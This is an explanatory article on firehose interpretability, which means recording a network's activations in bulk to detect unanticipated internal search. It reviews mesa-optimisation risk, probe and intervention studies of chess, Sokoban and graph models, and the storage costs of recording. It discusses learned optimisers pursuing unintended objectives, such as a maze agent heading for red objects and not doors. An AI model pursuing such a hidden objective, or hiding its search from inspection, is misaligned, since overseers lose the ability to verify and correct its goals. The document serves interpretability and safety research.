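# Recording neural network activations in bulk to detect unanticipated internal search

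## What is the firehose proposal, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Firehose interpretability is a proposal for studying neural networks by measuring a very large number of their internal variables at once, without first choosing a hypothesis to test. NicholasKees and janus proposed it in *Searching for Search* (2022) while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They wanted to know whether networks learn internal search, meaning computation that generates several options, evaluates them and uses the evaluations to choose. Nobody had a good account of what such search would look like inside a network, so nobody could say which test would detect it. Search is unanticipated here when the investigators have not specified beforehand its goal, how the network represents the options, or when the search runs.

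### Activations, probes and interventions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, each of which applies its own calculation to the output of the layer below. One complete run from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and the numbers the network computes during it are its activations. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed, but activations change with every input, so a record of what the network did on a particular occasion has to include them.

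Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. If the vector is 4,096 numbers long, the token "queen" is represented by one list of 4,096 numbers at layer 20 and a somewhat different list at layer 21. The individual numbers don't necessarily correspond to anything a person would recognise.

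Researchers have two standard ways of interpreting these lists. One is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from activations. Researchers label inputs for the property (for example, whether a sentence mentions a queen), run them through the network, and fit the classifier to the resulting activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that if the classifier is linear, the fit picks out a direction in activation space for the concept. The other is the intervention, in which a researcher changes an activation during a forward pass and observes the effect on later layers and the output.

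### Why internal search would matter

The worry about search goes back to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Behaviour alone can't establish that a system is an optimiser, because the definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably without running any search, because its designer did the searching.

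Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, counts as an optimiser on this definition because it searches over weights. The trained network usually need not be one. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and they call the criterion by which it selects among options its mesa-objective. Programmers never write down the mesa-objective. It is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and several different objectives can do that equally well. Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent may navigate very competently to the wrong thing. Closing the gap between the training objective and the mesa-objective is the inner alignment problem.

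Why would a network learn to search when nobody asked it to? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let training have a total of $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where each bit halves the set of policies still in play, and let the environment consist of $N$ situations that each require a completely different policy. Training can tune the network for each situation directly, or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search routine that supplies $x$ bits of its own whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

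$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and a search routine takes 400 bits to build and supplies 10 bits to each situation. With ten situations, direct tuning gives each one 100 bits and the search routine gives only 70. With a hundred, direct tuning gives 10 and the search routine gives 16, so a more varied environment favours search. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on questionable simplifications. It also leaves out whether gradient descent could find such a routine by small steps, a difficulty they discuss separately. They say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe optimisation that worries them. Because there was no general, precise definition of an optimiser, they expected it to be hard to judge whether a given model was one.

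Locating the search might still be very useful, though. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed finding the network's internal concept for whatever we want it to aim at, finding its search process, and making that concept the target of the search. In his view, this would eliminate the inner alignment problem but leave open the choice of target. He did not think the scheme was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

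The discussion under his post shows that whether search can be usefully retargeted depends on the form it takes. One commenter thought retargetable search was a very specific hypothesis about how intelligence works, and gave it a low prior. He argued that a model can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the important work has gone into deciding which plans to generate, and changing the target of the final comparison may not help. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Its search is retargetable in principle, but the heuristics that make it fast only help with winning, and many of them would be useless if the goal were to maximise the number of pawns it ever has. The reply was that a search process can produce heuristics as it goes by dropping constraints from a problem, and that such heuristics depend on the environment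 more than on the goal. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a guide.

*Searching for Goals* reports an attempt to find and change the goals of a reinforcement-learning agent in a toy open-ended environment. It concludes that the agent had goal-conditioned reflexes, which were at least partly retargetable, but no retargetable long-horizon reasoning. We can't infer much about large models from one small agent, but the result is a reason not to assume that goal-directed behaviour must come from a search process.

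### The case against narrow tests

*Searching for Search* begins from uncertainty about what counts as search, and NicholasKees and janus describe the post as a loosely structured collection of thoughts and confusions. People agree that some hand-written algorithms search, such as Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of moves and scores them, but they disagree about whether natural selection and gradient descent do. An image classifier narrows a huge range of possible pictures down to one label, but hardly anyone means that when they worry about mesa-optimisation. So an experiment can't yet settle whether a network is searching.

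The post does suggest a conventional way forward, which is to work out what properties learned search ought to have and then look for them in transformers trained on mazes or chess games. Most of its argument about method concerns how such experiments go wrong, and it starts with probes. The example is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a study of the neural network inside DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero combines this network with a hand-written tree search, and the study examined the network alone. At the end of each of its 20 main layers the network has 16,384 activations, 256 for every square of the board. The researchers took positions from human games, computed the value $c_n$ of some chess concept for each position $n$, and fitted a linear probe to the activations $\mathbf{z}_n$ by minimising

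$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_1 + |b|\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training positions, up to 100,000. The first term penalises wrong predictions, and the second pushes most of the probe's weights to zero, so it relies on a small part of the layer. They repeated this for many concepts at every layer and many points in training, and scored each probe on positions it was not trained on.

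One of the concepts was "king safety", as the engine Stockfish 8 calculates it. NicholasKees and janus object that a probe which predicts king safety may instead be detecting something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board. This is plausible because Stockfish's score depends on how many pieces attack the squares around the king and how many pawns stand near it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* acknowledges that a good probe score does not distinguish the concept from a confounder. Testing on new positions does not rule out a confounder, because it could be present in those positions too. The study's control with random targets addresses a different problem, which is that a probe may be flexible enough to fit anything.

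I wouldn't rely too much on the piece-count example, because the study includes a partial check on it. A linear probe can read each side's piece count from the raw input, before any training, so a concept that becomes readable only after training, and only partway up the network, must involve more than a bare count. But this rules out only one alternative explanation, and there are always others that nobody has thought to compare. Sharkey and colleagues add a limitation that matters even more for unanticipated search. Probes need labels for a concept that somebody has already defined, so they can only find what researchers were looking for. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

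NicholasKees and janus doubt that interventions solve the problem. Features of a position depend on one another, so it is unclear what it would mean to make a network treat the king as safe while leaving everything else unchanged. They also ask whether one could make a network trained on addition output 5 for 2 + 2 without damaging its arithmetic. The AlphaZero study gives a chess example. If a queen is pinned to her king, so that moving her would expose the king to check, no change to the board can remove the opponent's chance to capture the queen without also putting the king in check. A researcher could instead edit the activations that the probe uses to detect "can capture queen", but this may push the network into a state that no real position produces. The later layers may then compute nonsense, which makes a change in the output hard to interpret.

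This is a reason to intervene carefully more than a reason not to intervene. Some edits do less unintended damage than others, and researchers can measure the damage. Still, a single intervention on a single feature seldom gives a clear answer.

The last objection applies even to an experiment with no confounders and no collateral damage. Researchers start from a general hypothesis, such as that a network explicitly proposes candidate solutions, but they test whether it does so in a format that a linear probe can read. The probe may find nothing because the network proposes candidates in some other format. It may also detect a correlate that plays no part in proposing candidates.

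In the AlphaZero study, probes could predict whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move, and their accuracy rose through the layers. The researchers inferred that the network performs at least one move of lookahead. That may well be right, but a collection of detectors for common mating patterns could produce the same accuracy curve without representing a move and its consequence. Someone interested in search wants to know whether the network is looking ahead or matching patterns.

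NicholasKees and janus say that a negative result allows no strong conclusion about the original hypothesis. How far that holds depends on how many of the possibilities have been tested. If there were ten plausible formats for candidate solutions and careful tests had ruled out nine, the hypothesis would be doubtful. Nobody has such a list for internal search, so nobody knows what share of the possibilities a failed test has eliminated. NicholasKees and janus mention auditing games as another remedy. In these exercises, one team knows what is hidden in a model and another tries to discover it.

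### From one bit to many

Under the heading "Firehose interpretability", NicholasKees and janus propose an alternative for cases where we don't know the right questions, or even the concepts in which to frame them. They think it makes sense then to move away from classical hypothesis testing and towards observations that carry many bits of information. An experiment with a yes-or-no outcome yields at most one bit, and only when both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If the researchers were already 90 per cent sure of a "no", the expected yield is about 0.47 bits. Richer observations require better instruments. NicholasKees and janus compare these to the microscope, which opened up the study of living things by making visible what no one could see before. They considered existing instruments for looking inside networks crude, and building better ones, along with places to explore the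 results, seemed critical to them. They add that measuring many variables together can make it possible to infer causes without intervening.

The contrast between testing and observing is less sharp than this suggests, because a researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and still record far more than the answer requires. The informal post *exploratory what does it mean that an experiment is high bit* separates the steps of an experiment from the observations recorded along the way. It credits John Wentworth with noticing how many people run one-bit experiments.

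The AlphaZero study gives an example. The researchers had trained a probe to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position, and they examined the positions where its errors were largest. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. The probe was apparently responding to the possible capture, which Stockfish's score leaves out because Stockfish handles exchanges in a separate search. The researchers had not set out to test this, but noticed it because they had kept the errors and looked at them. They report that it was the first combination of concept, layer and training stage they tried. Still, only people who could read a chess position could see what the 12 had in common.

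The firehose passage is only three paragraphs long and leaves most of the plan unspecified. It does not specify which activations to record, from which layers, or for how many tokens. It also sets no storage budget and describes no algorithm for sorting through the record or alarm for flagging anything unusual. Anyone who wants these details has to assemble them from later work. The obvious follow-up, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, did not develop them either. That project, by a researcher who had worked with the two at Conjecture, concentrates on small models trained on spatial tasks, which is closer to the conventional route described in the same post as the firehose proposal.

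*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes HARP, a later system that suggests how a component of the proposal might work. HARP gives a language model access to a database of activations. Given an activation to explain, the model retrieves similar ones, forms a hypothesis about what they share (such as "music-related content"), and constructs a linear probe for that hypothesis. It then removes the corresponding direction from the activation and repeats the process on what is left. The model forms its hypotheses from activations already recorded, much as NicholasKees and janus wanted, although it still turns each hypothesis into a probe.

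Other researchers want more hypothesis testing, and a large record strengthens their case. If each of the 4,096 numbers in one activation vector is checked for an association with chess, using a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate, about 205 will pass on average even if none has any connection with it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain scan in which a dead fish appeared to show activity, proposes comparing every explanation with what the same method produces on null models. These keep the network's architecture but disrupt the computation that the explanation is supposed to describe. If $k$ of $n$ null models score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. If none of 99 null models scores that well, the p-value is 0.01.

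## What would search look like in a record of activations?

Researchers may fail to anticipate what an internal search is for, how the network represents it, or when it happens. Each of these causes a different problem for someone working from a recording.

An unexpected goal can go unnoticed even when the search is visible. If Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent searches for routes, its activations could look much the same whether it is looking for doors or red objects. An investigator could find the search but mistake its goal, unless the record includes mazes where the two goals lead to different places.

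An unexpected representation can hide the search completely. *Spectral Journey* (2025) examines a transformer trained to predict shortest paths in graphs, which consist of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). The model relies on distances between the vectors that represent edges. Anyone looking for a search that moves outward from the start, a little further at each layer, would miss it. That is a natural thing to look for, and other researchers found a layer-by-layer mechanism in a six-layer model trained on paths through trees.

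A network may search only on inputs where researchers don't expect it to, and if nobody recorded its activations on those inputs, no analysis can recover the search. For example, a chess network might look ahead in sharp positions but use rules of thumb in quiet ones, and a language model might plan where most people would assume it improvises, as when it chooses a rhyme before writing the line.

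### Traces, and why they may be missing

A textbook search program generates options, scores them, drops the bad ones, sometimes returns to one it had dropped, and takes longer when the problem is hard. If a network did the same, a record of its activations might show several options represented at once, a quantity that tracks how good each one is, a provisional choice that changes before the output, a return to an abandoned option, and more computation on harder problems. A network could also search without leaving any of these signs.

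If a network searches over constraints, the record will not contain candidate solutions. NicholasKees and janus give the example of threats in chess. If the opponent threatens mate, every acceptable move has to deal with the threat, so a network that identifies the threat rules out most moves without representing any of them. Its activations would then encode threats but no candidate moves. The network might also solve a simplified version of the problem first, in which case its candidates would be solutions to the simplified problem, not the original one.

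Even when the record contains the candidates, they may be hard to recognise. Strong chess players remember real positions better than novices do because they store familiar groups of pieces as units, and this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. A network could compress its options in a similar way. Compression removes the regularities that distinguish a signal from noise, which is why the bytes of a zip file look almost random. An unsupervised method may therefore have fewer regularities to detect when the network's representation is more efficient.

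A search process can evaluate options without scoring them, by ranking them or discarding some by rule. Evaluation is also harder to find in transformers because their layers don't share weights. A network that needs the same evaluation at five depths has to learn it five times. It may learn a different form each time, in which case no single direction in activation space would represent "good option" at every depth.

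Revision and backtracking take serial steps, and a transformer's forward pass has few of them. Information moves up through the layers and never back down, so a 15-layer network can't try a line of play, reject it and start again a hundred times before it produces an output. It can process alternatives in parallel, but that doesn't involve abandoning one and going back to try another.

The amount of computation in a single pass does not show whether a network is searching, because a standard transformer does the same number of calculations for every token, however hard the problem. Difficulty can change only the values of the activations. The amount of computation varies only in networks that run repeatedly before acting, or in language models that write out their working before they answer.

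A language model's search can extend over many forward passes. Each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can write down one approach, write that it fails, and start on another. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a simple version of this, depth-first search, which follows one path to a dead end and then backs up. The model received a graph and the list of vertices visited so far, and had to predict the next vertex. Three layers were enough to learn the task at every graph size tested, although larger graphs made it harder to learn. Each prediction carries out one step of the search, so backtracking appears only as a jump between one prediction and the next.

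A recording therefore has to keep, for each activation vector, the run it came from, its layer, its position in the text and everything the model had written by then. The text alone isn't enough, because attention also carries information from the activations at earlier tokens to later ones. A plan could therefore persist for many tokens without the model ever writing it down.

### Can a definition guide the search for search?

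*Searching for Searching for Search*, a post written mostly in 2022, looks for a definition of search precise enough to guide detection. It starts from Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. A selection process can produce and evaluate any of the available options before choosing, while a control process produces only one, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating up or down by a fixed rule. The boundary is blurry, since one could describe the thermostat as searching over "up" and "down". It is blurrier still in neural networks, which have a limited number of steps and so have to approximate any long search by a series of heuristics. Selection and control may therefore both end up as collections of heuristics.

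The post compares three algorithms. "Babble and prune" generates random options and uses the best to guide the next batch. Gradient descent holds one option and keeps adjusting it. Binary search begins with the whole space of options and discards half at each step. A snapshot taken midway would show a crowd of options in the first, a single option in the second and a shrinking set in the third. To cover all of them, the post lists ten substeps, without claiming that the list is complete:

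- generating new options
- eliminating options
- evaluating options by giving them scores
- comparing options, which ranks them without scores
- modifying an option's properties
- merging several options into fewer that keep the properties of the originals
- splitting options, the reverse of merging
- thinking, which leaves the options alone but changes how the process considers the input
- rearranging the way options are grouped or ordered
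- selecting a subset to carry forward, including the final choice

The options may be actions, outcomes from which the process works backwards, or intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze. A single process can mix all three. The substeps also overlap. For example, merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other. So even a complete description of what happened to the options might not show which substeps the network performed.

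The resulting definition covers any process that uses its input and background assumptions to generate sets of actions, outcomes or intermediate points, repeatedly generates new sets from the old ones, and ends by choosing a single action. The post's author thinks this captures everything that could reasonably count as search, but is far too broad to help anyone find search in a network. That seems right, since almost any deep network that outputs an action would fit a loose reading of the definition.

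The post suggests looking for individual substeps, which have more precise definitions. This is more practical, but finding one substep is only weak evidence of search. For example, a chess network can evaluate a position without considering any alternatives. The author has become less hopeful since 2022 and now thinks looking for search may not be worthwhile, partly because many processes that fit the definition have no consistent objective. Finding such a process might reveal nothing about the model's goal.

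### The Sokoban agent

Networks already studied in detail give a more concrete idea of what search might look like. The most detailed example is an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent trained over 250 million moves on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets. The agent has no built-in planning routine or explicit model of the game.

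The agent is a recurrent network, meaning it keeps a memory that it updates repeatedly. Its three layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the board, for a total of 6,144. The network updates these numbers three times before each move, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick. Researchers already had reason to suspect planning, because agents of this type solve more levels when forced to stand still for a few moves first.

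Bush and colleagues would call this planning only if the agent formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and chose two concepts to probe for: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The labels came from the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended.

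The smallest probes read the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and had only 160 parameters. Trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 others, they did far better than probes that received the raw board. Probes that also read the neighbouring squares did hardly any better, so the network appears to store its predictions about a square at the matching place in its memory.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly join into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several can grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues liken this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, in which paths from both ends meet in the middle.

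The routes also change when they wouldn't work. In one level, the arrows at the first tick marked a route for a box down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the following ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In another level, two boxes had routes to the same target for three ticks, although it was the only target one of them could reach. By the fifth tick, the other box's route led to a different target.

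Revision is plainly visible here, but the evidence for evaluation is less direct. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation from the disappearance of unworkable routes, and don't identify activations that encode how good a route is. Their examples also come from levels built to make plans easy to see. The probes give only one answer per square, so if the network represented two rival routes through the same square, the drawing would show at most one of them there.

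A further experiment tested whether harder problems needed more computation. In each level, the obvious first move pushed a box onto a target at the mouth of a corridor and sealed off another box inside. The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without waiting, but needed three waiting moves to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. In examples with 14-square corridors, the arrows grew backward from the far end, and the planned first move changed once they reached the mouth. This is good evidence of search, because the delay depends on how far the path has to grow.

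To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe learns a vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ for each answer $k$, and adding it to the memory $\mathbf{g}$ at a square pushes the network towards representing that answer there:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{w}_k.$$

They built levels with a short route and a longer one, then added "never" along the short route and an arrow pointing into the longer one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. There were 200 levels of each kind.

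| Edit by Bush and colleagues | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, learned vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, learned vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate on the agent's path had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across random probes. The gap between learned and random vectors is therefore more informative than the raw success rate. This gap is large everywhere except for the box's route in layer 1, where it is about 25 points. The decoded routes changed along with the behaviour, which suggests that the edits altered the plan and didn't merely disrupt the agent.

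Bush and colleagues knew which concepts to look for, at what scale (a single square), and in what format (one that a linear probe could read). Without knowing any of this, an investigator could still have plotted the 32 numbers as 32 small pictures of the board. Patterns spreading out from boxes and targets before the agent moved would probably have attracted attention, especially if they took longer to settle in longer corridors. The pictures alone would not have identified these patterns as future pushes, but the labels came from the agent's later moves, so a recording that included those moves would have contained everything needed to make the connection. AI agents have since rediscovered the planning.

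The agent also planned in a situation that few people would have thought to record. Bush and colleagues gave it levels in which the agent itself was missing from the board, so nothing could push the boxes. It still formed routes between boxes and targets, though in some levels these faded after many steps, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain. When the researchers removed a wall midway through a level to open a shorter route, the agent only sometimes switched its plan to that route.

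### Look-ahead in chess

An earlier study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), found something narrower in a stronger network. It examined the part of the engine Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, without the engine's usual tree search. This part is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It was trained on data from tree searches run by an earlier model, so it had searches to imitate.

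The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They then used activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from a slightly altered position and measures how much less the network favours the correct move. The third move in a puzzle is the player's next move after the opponent replies. Patching the layer 10 activation for the square where that move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among squares with no obvious reason to matter, patching the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

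They also found that one of the network's 360 attention heads, which move information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in that head to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe correctly predicted the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network.

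So the trace is a representation of a future move that affects the present choice. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this using 609 puzzles that have an alternative line. Altering the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other. This is consistent with the network comparing lines, but a network that scored each first move separately might also switch to its second choice. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, and the effects depended heavily on the type of position.

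*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to test whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally and is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, recording activations only on positions the network gets right would miss some of its look-ahead.

Jenner and colleagues used a lot of prior knowledge. The puzzle database listed the best line of play, and they guessed that the network would store a future move at the squares it involves. They needed less for some discoveries. They found the important head by patching every head in turn, and they identified 78 others that follow the movements of knights, bishops or rooks by looking at attention patterns. Those patterns would have stood out in an unlabelled recording. The backward link would have been much harder to notice. It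 was the largest entry in its head in only 29.8 per cent of puzzles, and without the solutions nobody could have known that the two squares belonged to the first and third moves.

### Searching a graph without backtracking

The small transformers that Saparov and colleagues trained on graphs show how search can work without trying one option after another. Except in the depth-first task described above, these models had to do the whole search in one forward pass. Given a graph with one-way edges, a start and a goal, the model had to output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. A model trained on ordinary random graphs, which mostly require only one or two steps of lookahead, did badly on longer searches. A six-layer model trained on graphs with evenly distributed lookahead, designed so that shortcuts wouldn't help, was nearly perfect.

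Saparov and colleagues call the algorithm the model learned "path merging". The token for each vertex stores the set of vertices reachable from it. If vertex 1's set contains 3 and vertex 3's set contains 5, the next layer can copy vertex 3's set into vertex 1's, which then also contains 5. Each layer does this for all vertices at once. Since merging can double a set at every layer, six layers could in principle cover 64 vertices, whereas a model that advanced one edge per layer would get only six edges from the start.

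*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which vertices are connected in graphs of diameter up to $3^L$, where the diameter is the greatest number of steps separating two connected vertices. But if too many training graphs exceed that limit, the model learns a heuristic based on how many edges each vertex has. Recordings from two models with the same architecture could therefore reflect an exact algorithm in one and a crude heuristic in the other.

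Path merging tracks many possibilities at once and grows steadily from layer to layer. It does not backtrack or visibly score routes, and easy graphs pass through the same layers as hard ones, so someone who expected search to look like a person trying out paths in a maze would not recognise it.

The researchers' method was more open-ended than probing for a chosen concept. They altered the attention weights one at a time, noted which changes affected the output, traced each important operation back to the parts of the input it depended on, and assembled the results into a diagram of the computation. They emphasise that this doesn't require knowing the algorithm in advance. To check for path merging, though, they sorted the operations into kinds that the algorithm predicts and discarded the rest. They tested 2,000 inputs and found the algorithm in almost all of them when they used trained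 models, but not when they used an untrained model. They acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics might be running alongside it. An unlabelled recording would have kept the discarded operations, but not the interventions that showed which operations mattered.

The models' small size also helped, since the method needs a great many forward passes. The models became less likely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and using larger models didn't fix this. So the result shows what search in a transformer can look like, but gives little reason to expect this form in a large language model.

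### Trajectories of reasoning models

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) produced one of the closest things to a recording of search in progress in large language models. They recorded models' activations as the models wrote out solutions to 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a set of logical conditions. They compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary instruction-following counterparts.

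At a given layer, the residual-stream vectors $\mathbf{h}_0, \dots, \mathbf{h}_T$ of successive generated tokens trace a path through activation space. The main measure was the path's directness, its end-to-end distance divided by the distance travelled:

$$D = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_T - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

Harder problems gave less direct paths, but models also write more on harder problems, and length alone makes a path less direct. The directness of a random walk falls roughly as one over the square root of its length, from about 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.03 after 1,000. Lower directness is therefore not enough to show that a model wandered between approaches. To account for length, Gjølbye and colleagues estimated how directness depends on it and correlated the remaining variation in directness with difficulty.

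The correction reversed the reasoning models' median correlation between difficulty and directness on programming problems from −0.73 to +0.41, so harder problems now went with straighter paths. Their counterparts' median ended up at −0.04. The two groups were closer in mathematics (+0.05 for the reasoning models against −0.11) and almost identical in satisfiability (+0.26 against +0.24).

These results are weak evidence about search. Directness reduces a whole solution to one number, so a model that tried three approaches could score the same as one that wrote a single long derivation. Reasoning training made almost no difference on satisfiability problems, where one would most expect search because standard solvers try assignments and backtrack. In programming, the effect was already visible in the first tenth of the solution, before much trial and error could have happened.

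The best hint of search comes from the generated text. Three language models labelled each sentence of the programming solutions. The corrected effect was associated with changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty in the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but mainly with checking in Phi-4-Reasoning. Gjølbye and colleagues present these associations as descriptive, because the labels and the paths come from the same text and what a model writes can shape its path.

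A more direct test would be to find the points within each run where the text changes strategy, and check whether the activations return to an earlier state. Gjølbye and colleagues have published their recordings, indexed by problem, model, run, layer and token position, so others could try this. The recordings cover only five layers of each model and every tenth token, so a brief switch might fall between samples. Even so, they take up about 3 terabytes.

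## How much data would a full recording produce, and what would it cost?

Anyone planning a fuller recording than Gjølbye and colleagues made can estimate its size with one multiplication:

$$\text{bytes} = T \times L \times d \times b \times s.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the width of the activation vector, $b$ the number of bytes per number and $s$ the number of sites per layer. A site is a point in a layer's calculation where the recorder copies a vector. The end of the layer is a common choice because the residual stream then includes everything the layer has added.

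Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, calculate the storage needed for a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, at 2 bytes per number. Recording one vector per layer takes 80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes per token, or about 1.3 megabytes. A run of 1,500 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes, or 5.9 gigabytes if the recorder also copies the outputs of each layer's attention and MLP (the part that processes each token separately). The text itself takes 6 kilobytes, at 4 bytes per token.

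Recording one site per layer is enough in principle. The residual stream entering a layer, together with the layer's weights, determines everything the layer computes, so an investigator can rerun that layer alone to recover the rest. This helps most with attention patterns, the tables of how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. An investigator would want these patterns because they revealed the heads that follow bishops and knights in Jenner and colleagues' chess network. But the formula doesn't cover them, and their size grows with the square of the text's length. With 64 attention heads per layer, they would take about 11.5 gigabytes for 1,500 tokens and 51 terabytes for 100,000, whereas the residual stream for 100,000 tokens takes only 131 gigabytes.

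### From one conversation to a whole service

A service that processes a trillion tokens a day would produce about 1.3 exabytes (1.3 million terabytes) a day per site, or 15 terabytes every second. Suppose, as an illustrative round number, that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month; the totals scale in proportion to this price. Keeping one day's recording for a month would then cost $26 million. After a year of keeping every recording, the service would hold 478 exabytes and pay $9.6 billion a month to store them. Counting on falling prices would be risky, since Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the manufacturer Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

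A trillion tokens a day is no longer a large volume. Google (2025) announced in July 2025 that it was processing 980 trillion tokens a month. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) reports that this had risen to 3.2 quadrillion a month by May 2026, or over 100 trillion a day. It also reports that Google's model APIs, which developers use to access its models, were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports that China as a whole was using more than 500 trillion a day as of June. If all of Google's API traffic went through a model the size of the example, recording one site per layer would produce 60 exabytes a day.

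These counts are rough. Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026) reports that one company's figure can vary almost fourfold depending on what it includes. The counts also overstate how much there is to record. When an agent sends the same long conversation back to a model at every step, the server usually reuses cached intermediate results, so the model computes no new activations for the old part. According to Tom's Hardware, more than 85 per cent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, come from cached prompts. In August, the seven-day average for agents there was 7.3 trillion tokens, apparently per day, so models processed at most 1.1 trillion of them afresh. A recorder can skip the cached tokens, but it must then link each run to the earlier recording of the reused text, or the beginning of the conversation will be missing.

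### What researchers have stored so far

The largest stores of activations come from projects that train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs on three sites in every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and on a few layers of a third. At 4 bytes per number, the activations for eight billion tokens at one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 100 tebibytes (110 terabytes), and the whole project took up about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes). Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, reports storing about 110 petabytes, nearly five times as much. The trillion-token service would pass that total in two hours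 if it recorded one site per layer.

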